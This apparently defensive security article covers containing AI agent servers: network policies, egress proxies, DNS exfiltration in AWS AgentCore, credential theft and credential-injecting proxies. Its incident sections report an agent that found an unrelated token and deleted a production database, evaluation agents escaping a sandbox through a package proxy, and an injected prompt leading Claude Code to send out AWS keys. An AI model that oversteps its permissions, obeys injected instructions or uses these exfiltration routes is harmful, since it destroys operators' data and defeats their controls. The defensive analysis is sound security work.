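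### How Kubernetes decides whether to allow a connection

Egress is network traffic leaving a process or network, and ingress is traffic entering it. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy is a list of permitted connections for a group of pods. It selects the pods by their labels, such as `role=worker`, and applies to ingress, egress or both.

Suppose a queue worker tries to connect to PostgreSQL. If no egress policy selects the worker, the connection is allowed out. If one or more do, the connection must match a rule in at least one of them. The same test applies to the ingress policies that select the PostgreSQL pod. Both ends must allow the connection, and replies to an allowed connection pass automatically.

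Policies can only add permissions, so their order doesn't matter, and the standard has no explicit deny rule. If a colleague adds a permissive policy to get a tool working, another policy can't override it, so someone has to find the original and change it.

Two details of the file format are easy to get wrong. If a policy has no egress rules and doesn't state which directions it covers, Kubernetes applies it to ingress only, so an operator who leaves the egress list empty to block all outgoing traffic blocks none of it. The second detail is how a rule combines a namespace (a named division of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel namespaces that make up a container) with a pod label. If both are in one list entry, the rule permits only pods that match both. An extra dash splits them into two entries, and the rule then permits every pod in that namespace, plus any pod with that label in the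 policy's own namespace.

Kubernetes stores these policies but doesn't enforce them. Tigera's *Get started with Kubernetes network policy* explains that enforcement requires a network plugin, such as Tigera's own Calico. If the cluster's plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them without an error, but they have no effect. Standard Kubernetes policies also can't log blocked connections, so an operator should test a policy by trying a forbidden connection from inside the pod.

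Even with a good plugin, Kubernetes lists several gaps that matter for an agent server:

- Most plugins can't apply pod rules to a pod that uses the host's network.
- A policy can't block traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on.
- All containers in a pod have the same network permissions, so a code runner placed beside the worker in one pod can reach the worker's database.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a time.
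- A new policy may not close connections that are already open.

Quarantining a compromised worker with a strict network policy may leave the intruder's existing connections to the database or an outside machine open, so it's safer to stop the pod as well.

### A default-deny policy for an agent server

Default deny is a policy that blocks every connection not expressly permitted. For an agent server, the operator starts with one policy that selects every pod in the server's namespace, names both directions and contains no rules. This blocks everything, including name resolution. The operator then adds a policy for each part of the server:

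| Pods | May accept connections from | May open connections to |
|---|---|---|
| API server | The load balancer that passes on users' requests | PostgreSQL, Redis, name resolution |
| Queue worker | No other pod | PostgreSQL on TCP port 5432, Redis on TCP port 6379, name resolution on port 53, the egress proxy on its one port |
| PostgreSQL and Redis | The API server and queue worker, each on the one port | Nothing |
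| Egress proxy | The queue worker | Name resolution, and internet addresses outside the private ranges |

The worker's policy lets pods labelled as queue workers open connections only to the database, the cache, the cluster's name servers and the proxy, on the stated ports. PostgreSQL and Redis can still answer queries because replies need no rule. An operator who copies backups elsewhere will have to permit that traffic.

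The proxy's row needs as much care as the worker's, because if the proxy could connect to internal addresses, an intruder in the worker could use it to make connections that the worker's own policy forbids. The operator should therefore exclude the cluster's address ranges and the cloud metadata address, from which programs can often obtain credentials, from the proxy's allowed destinations.

The table deliberately omits the Kubernetes API, through which programs create and delete pods. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) also leaves it out, even for agents that manage a cluster. Those agents send requests to a gateway, which checks them and passes them to separate tool servers that hold the permissions. An agent server that creates its own sandboxes could use the same arrangement.

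Many operators rent a database from their cloud provider. Such a database has no pod for a rule to select, so the rule has to give an address range instead. According to the Kubernetes documentation, networks often rewrite addresses on the way out of a cluster, and plugins differ in whether they apply policies before or after the rewriting. A rule that works on one cluster may therefore block the database or restrict nothing on another.

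These rules would have stopped the poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 from sending secrets directly to the attackers' domain, though the added code could still have read every secret in the process. The rules don't limit what an intruder does over a permitted connection, such as the worker's connection to PostgreSQL.

### Why a list of addresses goes out of date

In the table, the worker's internet traffic goes through a proxy because a NetworkPolicy can only filter that traffic by address and port. A model provider publishes a host name, and the addresses behind it change as the provider adds machines or moves traffic. If an operator allows only today's addresses, the agents may lose access next week. Allowing the provider's whole cloud avoids these outages, but it also lets the worker reach every other customer's servers there, including any that an attacker rents.

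Some plugins accept host names. Cilium, an open-source one, can permit a name and keep track of the addresses it currently has. Podala Narasimha considers this kind of policy essential for agents and compares what the three largest cloud providers offer:

- Microsoft's Kubernetes service has it as a paid add-on, which may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second from one pod.
- Google's includes it in one version of its network software, with a limit of 50 addresses per name.
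- Amazon's standard plugin lacks it, so the operator has to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.

Amazon's customers can also filter by domain at the edge of their private network. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes doing this for agents with AWS Network Firewall. All three providers also sell a private connection to the model service. This gives the service an address inside the customer's network, so an ordinary address rule is enough.

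A plugin that allows traffic by domain name still enforces the rule by IP address. If a permitted site shares an address with others, as sites on large content delivery networks do, the rule also allows connections to those other sites. A proxy can be more exact because it can check the domain name requested in each connection.

### What an egress proxy can see

When a worker uses an egress proxy, it connects to the proxy and requests a host by name, such as its model provider's. The proxy checks the name against a list of allowed hosts. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses the request. The network policy blocks any program that ignores the proxy setting and tries to connect directly.

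Most of this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol HTTPS uses. A proxy that doesn't decrypt it can log the host name, the amount of data and when it was sent, but not which page or file the worker requested, whether the worker read or changed something, or whose account it used. The worker might also give the proxy one host name and request a different host inside the encrypted connection. This can work when both hosts are behind the same content delivery network, although many of these networks now refuse such requests.

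The proxy has to decrypt traffic to inspect more of it. The operator creates a certificate authority (a key used to certify the identity of websites) and sets the worker to trust it. For each connection, the proxy impersonates the destination, decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real server. This lets the proxy permit reading from a service while blocking changes to it, or permit one account and refuse the rest.

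Decrypting traffic makes the proxy worth attacking, because every prompt, answer and key passes through it in readable form. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. The proxy needs complicated code to interpret what it decrypts, and a flaw in that code may let an attacker get around the rules.

Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released in October 2026, can base network rules on what an agent has already done. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that keep a shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whichever program read it. Other rules can cap payments at $100 a day or Slack posts at three in ten minutes. The network gateway can also add credentials to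 requests, so the agent never holds them.

The history doesn't record reads of files that the operator has granted the agent directly. Marc Brooker of AWS also concedes that the design requires trusting more code, including interpreters, and that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. Strands Box is a preview that runs only on Apple computers, so it can't yet protect a Linux agent server, though AWS plans a Linux version.

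For most agent servers, a proxy that checks hostnames without decrypting traffic seems the right place to start. It's simple and stops an intruder from sending data to an arbitrary machine. Decryption is worth the trouble for the few permitted services where an outsider could also have an account.

### Name lookups that carry data out

The default-deny policy above permits name resolution, which can carry data out. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns host names into addresses. A program sends a query to a nearby resolver, and if the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries the name server responsible for that domain. Anyone who registers a domain can run its name server and record every query it receives. Code in a sandbox can look up a name under the attacker's domain that contains stolen data, and the resolver will deliver it to the attacker's name server. The reply can carry instructions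 back. The channel is slow, but the sandbox never connects directly to the attacker, so a firewall that checks only connections won't block it.

Docker's internal networks once let containers with no route to the internet send data out through DNS lookups. On hosts with a local resolver, the Docker daemon forwarded these lookups from the host's own network, which did have outside access, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* (2024). Docker's developers fixed this in versions 26.0.0, 25.0.4 and 23.0.11.

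Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, is the best-documented recent case. Its Code Interpreter runs generated code in Firecracker microVMs, and customers choose how much network access the code gets. AWS described the Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could look up any public domain name. Although the microVM worked as designed, the company's researchers used DNS lookups alone to run commands interactively in the sandbox and to copy files from storage that the sandbox's role could read.

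BeyondTrust reported the leak on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had withdrawn it by November 17 "due to other factors", and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same leak separately in November. Its researchers had noticed that the sandbox held an address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and reasoned that if the sandbox could look up S3 by name, it might be able to look up other names too.

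AWS replied publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that code in the sandbox needed DNS to use S3. It changed its description of the mode to "limited" external access and told customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls.

The defence about S3 was weak. Using S3 requires looking up only Amazon's names, and AWS had scored the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity. AWS closed the leak on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust publicly disclosed the flaw. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that S3's name still resolved in the sandbox afterwards, while Google's didn't. S3 could apparently work without the leak, although the withdrawn fix suggests that the change was harder to make than it looks from outside.

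VPC mode, which AWS had recommended, has its own version of the problem. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same test code in each mode on April 26:

| Network mode | Connections that worked | Could it look up outside names? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anywhere on the internet | Yes |
| Sandbox | S3 only | No |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Only private connections the customer had set up | Yes |
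| VPC with a DNS firewall | The same private connections | No |

Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but Amazon's default resolver still looked up any domain name. A DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's own domain stopped this. Gebala didn't run a name server to receive leaked data, so the test showed that outside lookups worked but didn't demonstrate data theft. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already shown that such lookups can carry data.

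Gebala also suggests that AWS had tightened the sandbox before Unit 42 published on April 7, and that Unit 42 may actually have tested the Public mode. A simpler explanation is that the fix came on the date BeyondTrust gives, after Unit 42 published and before Gebala's test.

The description of VPC mode in AWS's *Resource management* could still mislead readers. It presents the mode as isolated from the public internet and doesn't mention the DNS firewall, which AWS told Unit 42 customers could add. An operator who moved from Sandbox to VPC mode for better isolation, without adding the firewall, would now have a leak that Sandbox mode no longer has.

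Kubernetes operators can make a similar mistake. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's paper limits an agent's connections to one model provider, a gateway and the cluster's name servers, but it lets the agent look up any name. Stolen data could leave through those lookups, even though the paper treats this network layer as a main defence against exfiltration.

An egress proxy makes it easier to stop data leaking through DNS lookups, because the proxy looks up outside names itself. The worker then needs to resolve only the names of the database, the cache and the proxy, and its resolver can refuse everything else. The proxy has to check its list before it looks up a name, because the lookup would send the data out even if the proxy then refused the request.

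### Permitted services that outsiders also use

A list of permitted hosts keeps data away from attackers only if the operator trusts everyone who can receive data through those hosts. If anyone can open an account on one of them, an attacker could send the data to their own account.

Sonrai Security demonstrated the problem in AgentCore after AWS had closed the DNS leak. Sandbox mode still allowed connections to S3, and the researchers found that code in the sandbox could read from and write to a bucket (an S3 storage area) belonging to another organisation, even if the sandbox had no AWS permissions. They used such a bucket to send commands in and get results out. A filter that checks host names would have detected only traffic to S3.

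Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents the access to S3 and can't know which buckets each customer needs. In VPC mode, traffic to S3 goes through an endpoint in the customer's network, and the customer can set a policy on the endpoint that permits only particular buckets. An endpoint policy seems a better control than a host list for any service that offers one.

The same weakness affects many services that agents use, including code repositories, chat services and document stores. It may also affect the model provider, which is the one destination an operator can't remove. Podala Narasimha accepts that whatever is in an agent's context goes to the provider by design. An intruder might also bring a key for their own account with that provider. If the provider keeps files or logs for each account, the intruder could send data from the worker to their own account and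 collect it later. Only a proxy that decrypts the request could tell the intruder's account from the operator's.

A permitted service can also have flaws. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got onto the open internet by exploiting flaws in a package proxy, a relay for downloading software libraries that their sandbox was allowed to use. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that a workload that takes over a service on its allow list can reach whatever that service can. It recommends letting the package proxy connect only to the registries it serves and blocking download-only clients from its administrative functions. It also recommends securing any service that untrusted code can reach as if that service were on the public internet.

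The proxy in the default-deny policy should also have restricted outbound access. An intruder has good reason to attack it, because the worker is allowed to connect to it and it can reach the outside. Its network rules should be as narrow as its host list permits, and a host-name policy or a cloud firewall should enforce that list a second time.

### Agents that need the open web

One objection to these limits is that many agents are useful because they can read any web page, and nobody can list in advance the sites a research agent will need.

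The operator can separate web browsing from database access by running the browser in its own pods, with a network policy that allows internet addresses and blocks all internal ones. The queue worker sends the browser an address and gets back the text of the page. An intruder who takes over the browser through a hostile page can still contact any machine on the internet, but can't reach the database or other internal services.

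AgentCore is already divided in roughly this way. The browser, the code interpreter and the runtime that hosts the agent are separate tools, and AWS says the browser is the one that needs internet access. A customer can therefore give the browser internet access without giving it to the code interpreter.

Podala Narasimha explains the benefit of this division with an idea that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta turned into a rule. Serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of the three reduces the damage. A browsing process takes untrusted input and can communicate outside, so it shouldn't have access to internal systems.

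The separation leaves two paths open. One is the text that still returns from the web to the worker, which may contain a prompt injection. Podala Narasimha proposes splitting the agent as well, so that a reader agent with few permissions handles untrusted content and a planner that never sees the raw text decides what to do. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works, and the split will be awkward for tasks where the next step depends on what a page contains.

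Data can also leave through the browser, because a web address can contain data, just as a looked-up name can. If injected text causes the agent to put a customer's record into an address and ask the browser to open it, the browser will send the record to whoever runs the site. This would not violate any network policy, because the worker contacted only the browser and the browser contacted only the web.

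The operator can narrow this path by letting the browser open only addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned. An agent that reads public pages and has no private data does not need that restriction, since it has little to leak. An agent that needs both public pages and private data in one task is harder to contain. The operator could let it browse first and cut off web access once it reads private data, as a Strands Box rule can do, or require a person to approve later web requests. Either choice makes the agent less convenient to use, and a person approving a long web address may not notice a customer record inside it.

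## Secrets inside the server process

An intruder who copies a cloud key out of an agent server can usually use it from any computer, where the server's network rules don't apply. The damage then depends on what the key gives access to and how long it stays valid.

### Where the secrets are

Many operators give the server its passwords and keys as environment variables, as in LangChain's simplest set-up. Other programs may be able to read them too, because Linux exposes the variables a process started with as a file. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), a program can read that file only if it passes the kernel's access check for debuggers, which a program running under the same account often does. The file doesn't reflect later changes, so if a server deletes a password from its environment after reading it, the original may remain in the file.

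Tool calls create an easier route to these secrets, one that doesn't require exploiting a flaw. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts. If a queue worker starts a shell for an agent without clearing them first, commands written by the model can read the database password and every model key.

Secrets stored in files are not inherited this way. systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, can give a service its secrets as files that only the service's account can open, and Kubernetes can similarly mount secrets into a container. But a shell running under the worker's account can open the worker's files, so the operator also has to run the agents' commands under another account or in another container.

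The server needs each secret in plain text to use it, so a copy ends up in its memory even if the secret came from an encrypted store and was never written to disk. Code running in the process can search that memory. *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a user's processes can examine one another's memory, which lets an attacker who takes over one program extract credentials from others under the same account. The optional Yama security module can restrict this, but it can't protect a process from code already running inside it.

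Kubernetes also gives every pod a token for a service account, the identity the pod's programs use with the Kubernetes API, unless the operator turns this off. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the token lasts an hour by default, and Kubernetes replaces it before it expires. Any container that mounts the token's file can read the token.

The token may be almost harmless. The default account can do little more than look up which functions the API offers, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. But an agent server that creates pods for its agents needs a more powerful account, and an intruder who reads that account's token can create pods too. A queue worker that never calls the Kubernetes API doesn't need a token, so the operator can leave it out by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false`.

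Kubernetes has no command for cancelling one of these tokens, but deleting the pod makes the Kubernetes API reject them. An outside service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will still accept a stolen copy until it expires.

### The cloud metadata service

Programs on a cloud machine often need other cloud services, such as file storage. On AWS, the operator attaches a role (a named set of permissions) to the machine, and programs fetch temporary credentials for that role from the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS), at a fixed address reachable only from the machine itself. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that this spared developers from copying permanent keys onto machines.

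The original version answered any plain web request. The second version, IMDSv2, requires a session token, and AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* describes the exchange:

1. The program sends a PUT request, a type of web request usually used for uploads, and states how long the session should last, up to six hours.
2. The metadata service returns a session token.
3. The program asks for the role's credentials and includes the token.
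4. The metadata service returns the credentials, and the program uses them to call AWS.

The hop limit restricts how far the reply in step 2 can travel. Every machine that forwards a network packet subtracts one from a counter in the packet and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The reply's counter starts at 1 by default. A program running directly on the machine still receives the reply, but a container with its own network address usually doesn't, because the host has to forward the container's traffic. Frichette, who writes about cloud security, notes that this keeps the reply from reaching Docker containers on the default network.

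| Route to the metadata service | With IMDSv2 required and a hop limit of 1 |
|---|---|
| A badly configured web firewall that passes on outsiders' requests | Usually blocked, because few of them forward PUT requests |
| An open reverse proxy | Usually blocked, because the proxy adds a header that IMDSv2 refuses |
| A flaw that makes the server fetch an address an outsider chose | Mostly blocked, because the outsider must send a PUT request and then reuse the token |
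| A machine that forwards outsiders' traffic like a router | Blocked, because the reply expires on the way out |
| Code in a container with its own network address | Blocked, because the reply expires at the host |
| Code in a container on the host's network | Open |
| Code running directly on the machine | Open |

AWS designed the session token to stop outsiders who trick a server into forwarding a request. An intruder with code execution can request a token just as any other program would. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes AWS's warning that potentially any software on the machine can view the metadata. For an agent server in a container, the hop limit therefore matters more than the token. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* makes the same point about Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where requiring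 IMDSv2 isn't enough unless the hop limit is 1.

Many machines have a higher hop limit. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, the Amazon Linux 2023 image requires the session token but sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. HCL Software recommends the same value to customers whose storage component can't reach the metadata. So an operator can require IMDSv2 and still let every container fetch the machine's credentials.

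On a Kubernetes cluster, those credentials belong to the machine as a whole. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* says the credentials let the machine attach network interfaces and look up information about the cluster, and that pods usually shouldn't inherit these powers. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach the metadata service by default on the managed clusters of Microsoft, Google and DigitalOcean too.

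The session token is valid only on the machine that requested it, but an attacker can take the role credentials it unlocks and use them on another machine, as Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* confirms.

### A key stored beside the data it protects

n8n, a popular tool for building automated workflows and agents, encrypts the credentials for its users' mailboxes, databases and cloud accounts before saving them, which seems to protect them from an intruder who can read the disk. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, it creates a random key at first launch and saves it in the `.n8n` folder. Operators can supply their own key through the environment variable `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY`.

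By default, n8n keeps its database in the same folder as the encryption key. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, points out that the two files together are enough to decrypt every stored credential on another computer. Encryption still protects a database backup stolen without the key, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can read files with n8n's permissions. If n8n runs several workers, each of them needs the key, so code execution in any one exposes it.

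In January 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed Ni8mare (CVE-2026-21858), a flaw that let an outsider read files from an n8n server without logging in. The main precondition, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), is a workflow with a web form that accepts file uploads without checking their type. The flaw affected versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0.

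The readable files included the user records and the secret that signs login sessions. Security Affairs' *Ni8mare flaw gives unauthenticated control of n8n instances* explains that an attacker could use these to forge an administrator's session, and administrators can run commands through n8n. A flaw that only let outsiders read files could therefore lead to code execution.

Cyera's figure of 100,000 potentially exposed servers, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*, looks high. Censys, which scans the internet, counted 26,512 exposed hosts with an affected version. Attackers could probably have entered fewer than that, because a server with an affected version may not have the form the attack requires. n8n had released the fix on November 18, 2025, so these operators had seven weeks to install it before the disclosure.

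GitGuardian later examined n8n's encryption key and its API tokens in two separate samples. For the key, it used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 31,793 n8n instances, of which 4,398 showed visitors an identifier derived from the key. The researchers calculated the identifiers that weak keys exposed on GitHub would produce and found 129 instances that matched. That is 0.4 percent of all the instances and about 3 percent of those they could test, though the test could only detect keys already on their list. They report that n8n stopped exposing the identifier in the same way from version 2.25.6.

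The other sample came from public commits on GitHub, which contained 4,576 n8n API tokens linked to 1,255 host names. GitGuardian could reach 896 of those instances, and 321 of them (36 percent) accepted at least one leaked token. Every server in this sample had a token in public view, so the percentage can't be applied to n8n servers in general. It does suggest that many owners never cancel a token they have leaked. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its figures are simple counts.

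Anyone with a leaked n8n token that allows editing workflows can use the stored credentials without decrypting them. On versions before 1.123.10 and 2.5.0, they could also exploit CVE-2026-25053, a flaw in n8n's Git integration, to read the encryption key and the database. GitGuardian recommends giving each team its own instance, so that one stolen key exposes fewer credentials, and running workflow code in a separate container with n8n's external task runners.

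n8n now uses two layers of keys, and n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* says that this becomes the default in version 3.0. A data key encrypts the credentials, and the original key encrypts the data key, which n8n stores in the database. Operators can replace the data key as often as they like. This gives little protection against an intruder who has the original key and the database, because the original key unlocks the data key.

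n8n can't change the original key on an existing database. If an intruder gets it, the operator has to set up a new instance with a new database. The operator must then replace every stored credential at the service that issued it, because the new key can't protect copies the intruder has already taken.

A server could instead leave its main key in a separate key-management service and ask that service to decrypt each credential. A copy of the disk would then not be enough to decrypt the credentials, and the operator would have a record of each request. But code in the server process could make the same requests.

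### Credentials issued when the server needs them

A static secret is a key or password that stays valid until somebody changes it. Workload identity avoids the need for one, because the platform gives a running program an identity that the program exchanges for short-lived credentials.

AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes the version for Amazon's Kubernetes service. The operator links a role to a service account. When a pod with that account starts, the cluster adds a token file to it. AWS's library inside the server sends the token to an agent on the same machine, which gets temporary credentials for the role from AWS. Each pod can have its own role, so an intruder in the queue worker gets the worker's permissions instead of the machine's.

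Even after an operator sets this up, the library may continue to use an old static key that nobody has deleted, because it looks for credentials in a fixed order and stops at the first it finds. An operator can keep pods away from the metadata service by blocking the whole range of local addresses it belongs to, but this may also cut off the Pod Identity agent, the safer source of credentials, because its address is in the same range.

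Workload identity works only with services that trust the platform's tokens. For a database that accepts only passwords, the operator can use a secrets manager, such as HashiCorp's Vault, to create logins on demand. The worker proves its identity to the secrets manager, which uses its administrator account on the database to create a user with a random password, fixed permissions and an expiry time. The secrets manager deletes the user when that time is up.

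If each worker has its own login, the operator can see in the database's logs which login an intruder used and revoke it without disrupting the other workers. But the secrets manager becomes a more valuable target. A connection can also stay open after its password expires, because PostgreSQL checks the expiry date only at login.

An agent that acts for users needs access to their data, such as their calendars. If the operator gives the server a single account that can read everybody's calendars, or stores a long-lived token for each user, an intruder would gain access to all of them. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines a way to exchange one token for another. The worker sends the user's current token to a token service, along with its own if the service has to identify who is acting, and requests a new token that only allows reading that user's calendar. The token service checks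 its policy and issues the new token, which can name both the user and the agent server so that the calendar's logs show who acted for whom.

RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so whether it is depends on the operator's policy. Token exchange also works better for agents that run while the user is signed in than for scheduled jobs, which may start when the server has no current token from the user. For those jobs, the server has to store some longer-lived permission.

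Most tokens of this sort are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Two other standards tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key:

- RFC 8705 (2020) uses certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection on which the client has proved that it holds the matching private key.
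- RFC 9449 (2023) has the client sign a short statement for each request. The statement includes the type of request, the address and the time, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token.

Both require support from the service that receives the token, and both fail if the intruder copies the private key along with the token. Keeping the key in hardware that won't export it prevents copying, but the server still needs to use the hardware to produce signatures, and an intruder in the server can do the same.

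### Renewal from inside the process

All of these credentials are much safer than static keys once they leave the server, but they protect less against an intruder who stays inside it.

| Credential | Copied to another computer | Used by an intruder still in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | Works until somebody changes it | Works until somebody changes it |
| Temporary role credentials | Work until they expire | The intruder can fetch new ones |
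| Database login issued on demand | Works until it expires, if the database is reachable | The intruder can request another |
| Token exchanged for one user | Works until it expires, for that user and service | The intruder can exchange again while the server has a valid token from the user |
| Token tied to a key | Fails without the private key | The intruder can use the key |

If the worker's credentials last 15 minutes and an intruder stays for three days, the worker has to renew them 288 times, and the intruder can use each new set or request more. Datadog Security Labs found that an intruder only needs to read the token file in the pod to get the role's credentials from the Pod Identity agent. The platform can't easily refuse these requests, because they come from the right pod with the right token.

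Short credential lifetimes still help. Most of the n8n tokens on GitHub would have expired before anyone found them, and the attackers behind the poisoned LiteLLM releases would have had to use each stolen credential soon after receiving it. Once the compromised pod is gone, the operator also knows when any stolen copies will stop working.

A credential that lasts only 15 minutes still gives an automated attack plenty of time. Limiting what the credential can do also protects against an intruder who stays in the process, so an operator who has time for only one improvement should usually narrow its permissions.

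### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates to April 24, 2026 an AI agent's deletion of the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a hosting company, and the agent deleted it with a token meant for managing domain names. There was no intruder, and the agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, rather than on an agent server. However, the token would have given an intruder's code on a server the same power.

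PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the company's system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it searched for a token that would let it delete a storage volume, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, but Railway's API also accepted it for deleting the production volume. The agent deleted the database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

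Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived and account-scoped, so it covered everything in the account. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane writes that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, down to one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

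Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations. A token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted the production database. But managing the live service's domains presumably required access to production, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that a project token can change domains without being able to delete volumes. The only option he describes as having granular permissions is meant for third-party apps. PocketOS needed a token limited to domain changes, and Railway may not have offered one for this purpose.

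A short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent found it, but a fresh token with the same permissions would have needed to last only nine seconds for the agent to do the same thing.

Railway eventually recovered the data, Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through the API, as it already did for those deleted through its dashboard. Railway enforces this delay itself, so it applies even when somebody steals a token or an agent misuses one.

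An agent server is harder to restrict than PocketOS's domain tool because it serves many users and tasks. Even if every token covers one user and one service, an intruder who stays in the queue worker can collect each user's token as that user's request arrives. Narrow tokens slow this down, but preventing it requires keeping credentials out of the worker.

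## Keeping credentials outside and adding them at a proxy

A credential-injecting proxy is a relay outside the agent's environment that adds the real credential to permitted requests. The agent can use a service without holding its key, so an intruder who searches the agent's memory, files and environment variables won't find it.

An agent can easily give away a key it can read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a harmless-looking prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file containing the employee's AWS keys and send it to an outside address. The agent followed them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model had little to detect because the instructions came from the user. If the real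 keys had been kept behind a proxy, the file would have contained nothing worth stealing.

### One request through the proxy

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer. Docker's *Architecture* follows a request through its proxy:

1. The agent prepares a request to a service, with a placeholder where the API key should be.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the host.
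3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits the destination.
4. It fetches the real credential for that service from the host.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real credential and forwards the request.
6. The response comes back through the proxy to the agent.

The placeholder is useful because some agents won't start without a key, as Docker's *Manage credentials* explains. In other designs the agent sends no credential at all.

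In step 3, the proxy can also check the request's method (such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting) and its path (the part of the address after the host name), then log the request. *Credential proxy*, a page in the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, describes a log that records each request's method, domain and path and the secret used, but not the headers, contents or secret values. After a break-in, this log shows which requests the intruder made with each key, and the intruder can't alter it from inside the worker.

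### Adding a key to encrypted traffic

The proxy has to read a request before it can add a credential, but most services accept only encrypted connections. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes three ways to handle this.

The simplest method is to give the agent a local address to use instead of the model provider's. The agent sends unencrypted requests to the proxy at that address, and the proxy adds the key and opens an encrypted connection to the provider. This takes one setting, but in Claude Code it covers only requests to the model.

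For other services, the proxy can decrypt the traffic as an inspecting egress proxy does, provided the agent trusts the proxy's certificate authority. The hosting company Vercel says in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that its firewall decrypts traffic only for domains where it has to inspect or change requests, and that it uses a separate certificate authority for each sandbox.

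The operator can also provide a tool that runs outside the agent's environment. For example, the agent might ask a git tool for a repository, and a program on the host would add the login. Nothing has to be decrypted, but someone has to write a tool for each service.

Some services need more than a key in a header. AWS, for example, requires the client to sign each request with its secret key. Anthropic's *Connect a service that isn't in the list* describes how the company's Agent Proxy handles this for Claude Tag, a product that lets people give Claude tasks in Slack. Software in the sandbox signs the request with placeholder values, and Agent Proxy replaces that signature with one made using the real key. This doesn't work if the software signs the contents in chunks.

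Anthropic recommends long-lived AWS keys for this setup where possible, because the connection stops working when a temporary key expires. This departs from the usual advice to use short-lived credentials, but it is defensible here because the sandbox never holds the key. However, anyone who breaks into the credential store gets a key that works until someone changes it.

### Closing the other ways out

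An agent that bypasses the proxy and connects to a service directly has no valid key. In a demonstration by ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning workflows, the worker can contact a wiki directly but gets only an error because it has no login.

An intruder could still use direct connections to send data elsewhere or look for the real keys. fnox warns that a process running under the user's account can ignore the proxy and read fnox's configuration, or run its command for fetching secrets. It recommends putting untrusted agents in a container or virtual machine with no access to the credential stores and no network access except through the proxy.

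Ordinary programs can bypass the proxy by accident too. Anthropic notes that the built-in `fetch` function in Node.js ignores the standard proxy settings by default. Its guide shows a container with no network access that reaches the outside proxy only through a socket file. A microVM can use a virtual socket in the same way. This arrangement seems the most reliable because a program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything outside.

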